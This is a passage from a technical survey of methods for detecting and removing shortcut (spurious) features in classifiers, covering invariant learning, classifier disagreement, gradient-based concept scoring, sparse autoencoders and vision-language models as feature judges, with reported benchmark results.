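Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each history and tested classifiers on images where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. LfF and EIIL use a first classifier's errors to guide training. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source, so it needs each image to be labelled with its source. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

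| Method | Shape is the task feature | Colour is the task feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, told the sources | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM did well on both datasets, and only IRM had information beyond the images and labels.

A theorem by Lin and colleagues generalises the example. They define the invariant features $X_v$ as the direct causes of the label $Y$, and call the other features $X_s$ spurious. The theorem states that if $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$, any joint distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, such as hospitals, can also be generated in another way, in which the invariant features include at least one that was spurious before.

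The proof exchanges the roles of the features. With one invariant feature, the joint distribution can always be written as

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

Read from left to right, this expression describes a process that generates the data by drawing the spurious feature first, then a label that depends on it, and finally the feature that caused the label in the original process. Both processes produce the same distribution of data, so no amount of data can rule out either one.

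### Assumptions that can fail

Methods that don't use group labels therefore need an assumption about how shortcuts differ from task features. Lin and colleagues think such assumptions explain why these methods succeed on the datasets their developers chose.

A common assumption is that the labels are clean, so an image that is hard to classify probably belongs to a minority group. Delzer and Bender's symmetric training sets have 16 minority images among 800. If annotators mislabelled 2% of the images at random, about 16 labels would also be wrong, nearly all on majority images. If a classifier relied on the background, its predictions would differ from the recorded labels on both the minority images and the mislabelled ones, so about half of the mismatches would be labelling errors. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) analyses this confusion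 mathematically.

Wrong training labels can greatly reduce the accuracy a correction method achieves. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AFR, which gives more weight to images with a high loss. On Waterbirds, AFR's worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 88.3% with the original labels, 58.7% with 10% of the training labels flipped, and 52.9% with 30% flipped. The paper's own method still reached 85.3% with 30% flipped, but it also depends on information from outside the training data, because it compares training images with validation images that have correct class labels and group labels.

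Many methods also assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the shortcut faster early in training, for shortcuts that are frequent in the data and have a stronger signal than the task feature. The method in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) has a similar requirement. It splits each class into a majority and a minority by checking whether each image's features lie closer to the centre of its own class or of another, and it leaves out any class where the shortcut is too weak to produce a split.

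The assumption was wrong for the digits when colour was the task feature. EIIL treated colour as the shortcut and scored 17.8%, far below standard training.

The assumption can also fail because a network learns both features at once, as Qiu, Kuang and Goel found in *Complexity Matters* (2024). They used artificial staircase functions, built from sums such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each $x$ is 1 or −1. Networks learn the short terms first and then use them to learn the longer ones. When both the shortcut and the task feature had this form, the network began learning both at the same time, so there was no early stage at which it had learned only the shortcut. The paper gives an example in which methods that rely on such a stage fail completely.

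A related assumption is that a classifier's errors fall mainly on minority groups. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the hope behind LfF is that its deliberately biased first network will be less confident on examples from the difficult groups early in training. But if that network has also learned some of the task feature, its errors will come from a mixture of groups.

This probably happened in another of Lin and colleagues' experiments. The task feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the shortcut matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, making the shortcut less reliable over the whole period. In the worst of four test environments, standard training reached 57.3% accuracy and EIIL only 16.8%. Errors also can't help identify shortcuts when there are none to examine, as when Delzer and Bender's network memorised its minority training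 images.

### The case for a human judge

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, conclude that shortcut detection requires people, though their method leaves a person only a small task. The method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. They chose the Beta-VAE, a variant that encourages these numbers to vary independently so that, ideally, each represents one property, such as brightness or zoom.

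The search has three steps:

1. Train the VAE on the dataset, describing each image by 10 or 32 numbers.
2. Rank the numbers by how well they predict the class. One ranking uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values for one class would have to move to match those for another. If the values are 0, 1 and 2 for one class and 3, 4 and 5 for the other, the distance is 3. A second ranking uses the weights of a simple classifier trained on the numbers.
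3. Change one highly ranked number at a time and let the decoder draw the result. A person looks at the series of images, works out what changes and decides whether it is relevant to the task.

The table gives the position of the shortcut in each ranking.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
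| Coloured digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon quality | Zoom | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Voice recordings (ASVspoof) | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

A person would have needed to review only three numbers per dataset. Bad lemons tended to appear in close-up and good ones from farther away, a shortcut that was apparently unknown before. In CelebA, the method also revealed gender as a shortcut, which heatmaps of a classifier's features had not made obvious.

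However, most of the shortcuts were already known, so "the top three" is a rule fitted to these results. The VAE analysis also doesn't involve the classifier. It finds correlations that a classifier could use, and an engineer still has to test whether the classifier uses them. One number can also mix two properties. In the COVID-19 images, the appearance of the lungs sometimes changed along with the patient's position, which would make it hard to classify that number as either spurious or valid.

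Deciding whether a correlation is valid may require knowledge of the world beyond the dataset. Müller and colleagues argue that a person must take this last step because machine-learning models learn from statistics alone and have hardly any such knowledge. This is a good argument against relying on the dataset alone, but it doesn't follow that the knowledge must come from a person inspecting each suspected feature. It could come from a written description of the task, a second environment, or a model with general knowledge, such as one trained on large collections of images and text.

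A task description requires the least human effort of these. In the follicle case, "Classify follicles by their cell layers and ignore their size" would identify size as the spurious feature. Someone who knows about follicles has to write it, but only once. With a shorter instruction such as "classify the stage of the follicle", the software would need another source for the fact that the stage depends on the layers.

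### Learning from a second environment

A second environment can help because a shortcut's relation to the label often differs between environments. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, is designed for cases where the environments are unrecorded but each example has additional information $Z$, such as its date or location. ZIN uses $Z$ to divide the data into environments, choosing the division that makes the relation between the selected features and the label vary most. At the same time, it selects features that keep this variation as small as possible.

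Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features under two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a division into environments based on $Z$. For every possible division, the environment must add nothing to what the invariant features already reveal about the label:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v).$$

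And for each spurious feature $X_s^k$, there must be some division that does add information, by at least a fixed amount $C > 0$:

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C.$$

The digits meet both conditions if $Z$ is the source of each image and shape is the task feature. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, so once shape is known, the source adds no information about the label. Colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label in the pooled data, but an average of 0.595 bits once the source is known. The difference of about 0.014 bits is small, but with enough data it can be used to tell the two features apart.

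The proof also assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature contributes information of its own, and that adding other features cannot hide a spurious feature's instability. It covers the selection of separate, directly observed features, with an extension to linear mixtures, but offers no guarantee for the nonlinear features of a deep network. Under similar assumptions, the two conditions are also necessary for ZIN. EIIL violates the first condition by giving each training example its own environment weight, so these weights cannot substitute for real additional information.

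The conditions rule out some obvious choices of $Z$, such as using the hospital's name to expose the colour cast in the symmetric version of Camelyon17. If each hospital has its own colour, the name adds no information beyond the colour, so the second condition fails. The name also predicts the label in 98% of cases, so it would help classify any slide whose tissue left doubt, which violates the first condition. A date might work better if the share of cancerous slides from each hospital changed over time.

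On CelebA, Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on smile recognition with gender as the shortcut, using other recorded attributes as $Z$. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% both for standard training and for ZIN with one attribute, but ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using gender labels. ZIN did not need those labels, but people had already annotated the seven attributes, which included age and glasses.

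More environments do not necessarily help. In a linear model analysed by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, the task features cannot be identified from any amount of data if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way everywhere. When the relations do differ, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

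where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ the number that matter for the task, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ a measure of how much they differ. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the difference between them cuts the total to a quarter.

Their general condition for identifying the task features also requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. Seven independent skin-image artefacts would therefore require eight hospitals, although fewer can be enough if the artefacts vary in a simpler pattern. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where there is enough data but no efficient algorithm can find the answer, assuming a related problem is hard.

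Comparing even ideal environments shows only which features are stable, and a stable feature may still be irrelevant to the task. If the tendency of larger follicles to be more mature is equally strong in every laboratory, comparing laboratories will not show that size is a shortcut.

### Choosing between classifiers with a few labels

Another approach is to train a classifier for each plausible interpretation of the data and ask a person to choose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced one such method, DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers, or heads, that each act as a separate classifier. All heads must fit the labelled training data but give different answers on a second, unlabelled set that includes unusual combinations, such as waterbirds on land.

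Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled data, and $I(f_i, f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. The last term stops a head from predicting the same class for nearly every image. DivDis makes the predictions independent rather than opposite because a head that always predicted the opposite of a background classifier would still be using the background. If the groups in the unlabelled set are the same size, a bird classifier and a background classifier agree on half of the images, which is the rate expected of independent predictions.

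The software then picks the images on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them. DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. The number of labels can be very small:

- Most experiments used 2 heads and 16 labels.
- On images that combined a digit with a car or truck, 1 label was enough to choose the better head. With randomly chosen images, 32 labels were enough.
- On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without any minority images in the training data, DivDis with 4 labels had a higher WGA than two other methods with 128. One of these was Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

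On that version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached a WGA of 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for standard training and 47.1% for Group DRO, which had no minority images to reweight.

One label can suffice because two heads that disagree about an image cannot both be right. Labelling random images is less efficient, and Lee and colleagues give a bound for that case. To select the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

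$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives 36 labels. With 20 heads it gives 54, so additional candidates cost little.

But the few labels only choose between heads, so at least one head has to be good. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that this depends heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was uncorrelated with the true label in that data, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the correlation moved away from zero. If the unlabelled images had the same near-perfect correlation as the training set, there would be almost no images on which the heads could disagree. An engineer therefore needs images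 from a suitable second environment, though most of them can stay unlabelled.

The choice of network also affects accuracy, which fell by up to 20 points when the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining replaced the best. Training more heads, up to five, did not make up the difference. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of classifiers can disagree with one another on at least half of the images without any of them beating chance. Disagreement alone does not produce a useful classifier, so DivDis also depends on the network's tendency to learn meaningful features.

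The results on more ordinary data were mixed. On the standard CelebA task, DivDis reached a WGA of only 55.0%. Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to examples that a first classifier got wrong, reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them. In chest X-rays, the shortcut for recognising a collapsed lung was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737. To get even this small gain, Lee and colleagues had balanced the unlabelled X-rays by whether a drain was present, which requires knowing about the drains.

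### Where the loop needs outside information

Software can find possibly spurious features without knowing the task, by listing predictive features or training classifiers that disagree, but judging which ones are spurious requires knowing the task. In the best case, choosing between two candidates takes one correct answer about one well-chosen image, and choosing among eight takes three yes-or-no answers. A sentence describing the task could replace these answers if the software can connect the sentence's words to the right features.

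Once someone has identified the shortcut, labelling other images that contain it and retraining the classifier require no further judgement about which features are relevant.

Accepting the result again requires outside information, because a classifier that still uses the shortcut can score well on a biased validation set. This step may also need many more labels than judging did. By Lee and colleagues' bound, reliably choosing the better of two classifiers could take labels for 877 randomly chosen images if their error rates differ by 10 percentage points, compared with 36 if they differ by 50 points. Labelling only the images on which the classifiers disagree would require fewer labels, but it would not measure the chosen classifier's accuracy in its worst group.

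## Ranking suspect features from inside the classifier

Even if a person has to decide which features are spurious, software can choose which ones they see first. The searches for outlier neurons rank features by how unusual they are, while a concept direction (CAV) can rank images only after someone has supplied examples of the artefact. Newer methods start from the classifier's mistakes or from the internal features that most affect its decisions. Several need no labels for the shortcut, and some also remove the suspect features without human review.

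### Following the gradient from a mistake

Suppose a network relies partly on the background and misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. The bird is in the picture, so the missing evidence for "waterbird" is probably the water. If the network misclassifies a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, the water probably caused the error. A feature is therefore suspicious if adding it would correct the first kind of mistake and removing it would correct the second.

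*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. The method uses a trained classifier and a held-out set of images with class labels but no group labels.

1. Split the activations into concepts. For each class, the software takes the images that the network assigned to it, cuts them into patches and records each patch's activations in the last layer before the output. It then approximates this table of activations $A$ as a product of two tables without negative entries, $A \approx UW^{\top}$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of activations that tend to occur together, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains.
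2. Collect the mistakes. False negatives are images of the class that the network assigned elsewhere, and false positives are images of other classes that it assigned here.
3. Move the activations $a$ of each misclassified image one gradient step towards the right answer, leaving the network's weights alone:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the correct label and $d$ is the step size.
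4. Express $a$ and $a'$ in terms of the concepts, and record which concepts are present (have an amount above zero) before and after the step.

Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Two averages measure how consistently the step adds the concept to false negatives and removes it from false positives:

$$E_{\text{FN}} = \frac{1}{|\text{FN}|}\sum_{\text{FN}} \left[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\right], \qquad E_{\text{FP}} = \frac{1}{|\text{FP}|}\sum_{\text{FP}} \left[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\right]$$

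The bias score is their mean:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}}{2}$$

In an invented example, a network has 10 false negatives and 20 false positives for the class "waterbird". The table shows how many images contain each concept before and after the step.

| Concept | False negatives | $E_{\text{FN}}$ | False positives | $E_{\text{FP}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1, then 8 | 0.7 | 18, then 6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
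| Webbed feet | 7, then 8 | 0.1 | 4, then 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if its score exceeds 0.55, so the software would flag the water but not the feet.

### Removing the flagged concepts

To test whether the flagged concepts matter, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from every test image's activations and rescaled the activations to their original length. They repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen concepts. All values are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

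| | Waterbirds, WGA | Waterbirds, overall accuracy | CelebA, WGA | CelebA, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.9 | 82.1 | 43.4 | 95.3 |
| Flagged concepts removed | 63.8 | 86.4 | 53.8 | 94.9 |
| Random concepts removed | 43.7 | 84.8 | 45.4 | 94.1 |

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without retraining. Removing random concepts did not help on Waterbirds, so the choice of concepts mattered. On CelebA, random removals gave such variable results that the comparison is less convincing. Both corrected networks remain far behind methods that use group labels. For one such method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), Vitry and colleagues quote a WGA of 92.9% on Waterbirds, with a larger network, and 88.3% on CelebA.

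The flagged concepts matched the known shortcut much better on Waterbirds than on CelebA. On Waterbirds, their average correlation with the background was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, their average correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other concepts. The patches for the CelebA concepts included lips, eye make-up, hairlines and dark backgrounds. Each of these is at most a partial sign of gender, which is spread over the whole face. Removing several partial signs could still weaken the influence of gender, which would explain why WGA improved.

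One of the CelebA concepts, whose patches show long blond hair, is harder to defend as a shortcut. Vitry and colleagues suggest that it may represent the hair's shape rather than its colour, but the patches show both, and colour is the task feature.

### What the gradient method still needs from people

Someone has to label the held-out images by class, and the network has to misclassify enough of them. In the symmetric datasets of Delzer and Bender, a classifier that used only the shortcut would make about four mistakes on the 200 validation images. Each class would then have two false negatives and two false positives, so $S$ could change only in steps of 0.25. A single image could raise a concept's $S$ from 0.5 to 0.75, past the threshold. When errors are rare, Vitry and colleagues recommend stress tests or images from a different distribution, but a person has to collect and label those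 too.

The settings also depended on known shortcuts. To choose the threshold, Vitry and colleagues used outlines of the birds to measure how much of each concept's patches was background. Concepts scoring above 0.55 averaged more than 80% background. They chose the patch size and number of concepts in a similar way. They then reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA, where the settings still worked to some extent.

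Vitry and colleagues were less successful on coloured digits, where the shortcut is the colour. Removing the flagged concepts lowered WGA from 31.2% to 23.0% when the held-out images had the same bias as the training data, and to 15.0% when they had no bias. Removing random concepts lowered WGA even more, so the flagged ones were probably related to colour. The researchers suspect that the concepts mixed colour with the shape of the digit, so removing colour also removed some of the shape.

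Finally, a person has to interpret the patches. Vitry and colleagues used an image classifier to suggest words for each patch, which worked well for backgrounds ("bamboo" for landbirds, "wave" for waterbirds). For the patches of long blond hair, it suggested "human hair" and "hair wig", which do not show whether the network used the length or the colour.

### ShortcutProbe

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) also start from mistakes, but their software goes straight on to correct the classifier. They assume that images from different classes that receive the same prediction probably share a feature irrelevant to the class. For example, if the network labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", both images may show a lake.

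The software looks for this shared feature in the activations $v$ of the last layer before the output. It learns a small number of directions, written as the columns of a matrix $A$, and projects each image's activations onto them. The projection $P_A v$ keeps only the part of the activations that lies along these directions. Training chooses $A$ to minimise

$$\ell\big(h(P_A v),\, \hat{y}\big) + \eta\,\lVert P_A v - v \rVert^2,$$

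averaged over images that the network assigned to a class $\hat{y}$, rightly or wrongly. Here $h$ is the network's output layer and $\ell$ is the loss. The first term is small if the projection alone is enough to produce the same prediction. The second, with strength $\eta$, keeps the projection close to the image's real activations.

The software then retrains only the output layer. Apart from a constant factor, it minimises the ratio

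$$\frac{\text{loss on the full activations}}{\text{loss on the projections}},$$

this time with the true labels. Suppose both losses are 0.2 at first, giving a ratio of 1. If retraining keeps the loss on the full activations at 0.2 but raises the loss on the projections to 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.25. The output layer still classifies the images well but can no longer do so from the suspected shortcut alone.

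The method needs held-out images with class labels. Zheng and colleagues used half of each validation set for detection and retraining, keeping mainly the images the network was most confident about. They used the other half to choose the settings, judging each classifier by its accuracy on its worst class, which requires no group labels. Training images were a poor substitute on Waterbirds because the network already classified most of them correctly.

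The table gives WGA in percent. The rival methods used the same half of the validation data, and DFR balanced the classes because it had no group labels.

| Dataset | Standard training | ShortcutProbe | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.8 | 90.3 (DFR) |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 83.4 | 77.8 (AFR) |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 22.0 | 75.0 | 72.7 (DFR) |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | 67.0 | 74.3 | 72.6 (DFR) |
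| CivilComments, online comments | 58.5 | 79.9 | 76.6 (DFR) |

ShortcutProbe had the highest WGA on all five datasets, although average accuracy on the chest X-rays fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. But DFR did almost as well on Waterbirds without looking for a shortcut, largely because the validation set is balanced. The half available for retraining has about 300 images that break the correlation, compared with 240 in the whole training set, so retraining on them corrects most of the problem.

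An experiment on the X-rays also casts some doubt on the detection step. Retraining worked worst without the projection term, but the term helped even when the directions in $A$ were random. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the software found the real shortcut. The directions are better evidence. On Waterbirds, ShortcutProbe learned two directions. The images that best matched one showed land backgrounds, and those that best matched the other showed water backgrounds. On CelebA, the two directions matched men and women. A person could have checked this by looking at five images per direction, but the method does not require this check.

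### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods depend on separating the shortcut from the task feature inside the network, which is difficult because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to undo this mixing. It represents the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the activations (5, 3) of the image with a ruler can be written as

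$$(5, 3) = 2 \cdot (1, 0) + 3 \cdot (1, 1),$$

which is two units of "ruler" and three of "lighting". An engineer who sets the first amount to zero removes the ruler and leaves the lighting as it was.

A real autoencoder has to learn these directions from unlabelled activations. It expresses the activations $x$ as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

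$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The penalty favours explanations that use few features at a time. This objective does not refer to human concepts, so whether a feature means anything to a person must be checked afterwards.

### SHIFT: a person marks the irrelevant features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to correct a text classifier in the hardest case, where the spurious correlation is perfect. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier that uses gender makes no mistakes on such data, so a method that learns from mistakes has none to learn from.

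Their procedure, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), ranks features by their effect on the classifier's decisions instead:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each autoencoder feature were zero. Gradients give an approximate answer for many features at once. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using the passages of ordinary text that activate it most and the words it makes the language model more likely to produce. The researchers did this themselves and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
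3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how often its answers would be correct as guesses about gender, where chance is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
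| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The person knew that the task was to predict profession, which the training data could not show. At a minute per feature, the review would take little more than an hour, and it required no labelled examples of the missing groups. Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure on ordinary neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Gender and profession are easy to recognise in text, but a pathologist might find features of tissue images much harder to name.

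### Replacing the person who marks the features

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to mark the features, because comparing autoencoders required running SHIFT many times. For each feature, the language model received five passages that activated the feature and five words that the feature promoted, and rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The software then removed influential features that the language model had rated as unrelated to the task.

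The language model often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept, which is the more dangerous mistake here because it leads the software to remove a task feature. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted any rating of 1 or more as related. They also labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the instructions where the ratings differed. After these revisions, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. That is moderate agreement on two familiar concepts, and it could be lower on examples not used in the revisions. The language model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

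The paper also describes a version without a judge, which trains a simple classifier to predict the shortcut, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to that prediction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adopted this approach to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. That makes sense for a benchmark, where the shortcut is known, but an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut does not have the labels needed to train the simple classifier.

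### Two uses on images

A few labels may be enough once somebody knows the shortcut. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) computed how strongly each autoencoder feature correlated with the shortcut's presence in labelled images. They then set the top 1% of features to zero and left the classifier unchanged. The table gives WGA in percent with 25 labelled images per group. In the skin images, the shortcut was a coloured bandage that appeared on half of the benign lesions and 0.5% of the malignant ones.

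| Dataset and network | Original | DFR | Autoencoder features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 |

The result for skin lesions with ResNet50 barely changed (74.3%) when the only labelled images were 50 benign lesions, half of them with bandages. An expert would not have to find any of the rare malignant lesions with a bandage, and labelling 50 images at ten seconds each takes about eight minutes. The advantage was smaller or absent with AlexNet, an older network, and with 200 labels per group DFR overtook the autoencoder method on skin lesions with AlexNet too. Ahsan and colleagues also had to know about the bandages beforehand, so their method removes most of the labelling, but someone still has to discover the shortcut.

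Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, attempt the discovery as well. They work with vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with descriptions like "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". One version of their method, DIAL, receives the names of the spurious features, such as "male" and "female". The other, DIAL+, has to find them:

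1. It removes each autoencoder feature in turn and records which removals change an image's predicted class.
2. It selects suspicious images, which lie closer to the centre of another class than to that of their predicted class, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different prediction.
3. It counts how often each influential feature decides the prediction in the suspicious images, and treats the most frequent ones as spurious.
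4. It removes the directions of those features, but only from the suspicious images.

DIAL+ uses no labels, not even class labels. It gets its information about the task from the written class descriptions and from what the model had already learned about images and language. The table compares WGA in percent.

| Dataset and model | Original | DIAL, told the shortcut | DIAL+, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
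| CelebA, smaller CLIP | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| CelebA, larger CLIP | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| Waterbirds, larger CLIP | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Skin lesions, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

DIAL+ usually performed nearly as well as the version that was given the shortcut, which suggests that its ranking often picked out something relevant. It brought almost no improvement on Waterbirds with the smaller model. The gain on the X-rays may also be smaller than it looks, since 44.8% and 48.3% are consistent with 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29.

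The choice of autoencoder greatly affected DIAL's WGA. With the larger CLIP model on Waterbirds, Yalavarthi and colleagues obtained 41.5%, 56.0% and 68.7% with three different types. On the X-rays, one type reduced WGA to 20.7%, less than half its original value. An engineer without group labels could not notice this directly.

### When a suspicious feature is a task feature

All these methods automate the ranking, and those that remove features without a further check also assume that the most suspicious features are spurious. That assumption can be wrong when a feature is medically valid but imperfect. An irregular border is a sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have one and some melanomas do not. A classifier that uses borders sensibly will therefore misclassify some of both. A gradient step towards the right answer could remove the irregular border from the misclassified moles and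 add it to the misclassified melanomas, which would give the feature a high bias score. ShortcutProbe could select the feature too, because the moles and melanomas that the classifier classifies as malignant both have irregular borders.

Vitry and colleagues also trained networks on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label, so there was no shortcut to find. Their threshold still flagged between one and two concepts per network on average. Removing these concepts lowered WGA from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of held-out images and to 75.5% with another. None of them scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would not have flagged them, but it would also miss some real shortcuts.

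Retraining or editing only the end of a network also assumes that the network has already learned the task feature but gives it too little weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar count this among the "tenuous assumptions" on which correction methods often rest. If the network never learned to recognise cell layers, removing follicle size would leave it with little information for classifying images.

Karvonen and colleagues also give a practical example of why the training data alone cannot identify the task. Classifiers built on a small language model relied mostly on gender, so the researchers removed gender features to classify professions better. Classifiers built on a larger model relied mostly on profession. The researchers then reversed the task and removed profession features, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% for the professors and nurses. The ranking worked in both directions,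 and the researchers decided which feature to treat as spurious.

A person can make that decision quickly when the list is short. Vitry and colleagues' method flagged about four concepts per network on Waterbirds and three on CelebA. A dermatologist shown a similar list could quickly rule out the irregular border as a suspect, but a concept that mixes two features, like the long blond hair, would need further testing.

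## Using vision-language models to name and judge features

Even when the list of suspected shortcut features is short, a person must still work out what each one represents and whether the classifier should use it. A vision-language model can attempt both tasks. CLIP only scores how well an image matches a given text, but larger models such as GPT-4o can describe an image and answer questions about it. They also have general knowledge about the world, which the classifier's training data cannot supply. How much work remains for a person depends on where in the debugging loop the vision-language model is used.

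### Starting from a description of the task

Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, look for biases in a finished classifier without any labelled images. Their method, C2B, suits an engineer who has downloaded a classifier and knows little about its training. The engineer supplies a short description of the task and the names of the classes, and the software does the rest:

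1. Propose features. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, lists features that might affect accuracy on each class. For birdhouses, it proposed shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical.
2. Write captions. The same model turns each value into a caption, such as "A photo of a spherical birdhouse".
3. Find images. The software retrieves 20 images per caption, either with the search engine Bing or by using CLIP to search CC12M, a large collection of web images. The captions serve as labels.
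4. Score each value. The software runs the classifier on the images and compares its accuracy $A_j$ for one value with its average accuracy for the other values of the same feature:

$$\phi_j = A_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} A_k$$

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 80% of cylindrical ones and 40% of spherical ones. The score for "spherical" is 0.40 − 0.85 = −0.45, so the classifier is biased against spherical birdhouses.

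A low score does not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. One classifier did worse on minibuses at night, but minibuses may be harder to see in the dark. The language model's list also determines what counts as irrelevant, because C2B treats everything on it as a possible bias. For example, C2B found that a face classifier was better at recognising high cheekbones when people smiled. A person would still have to decide whether that is a fault, since smiling lifts the cheeks.

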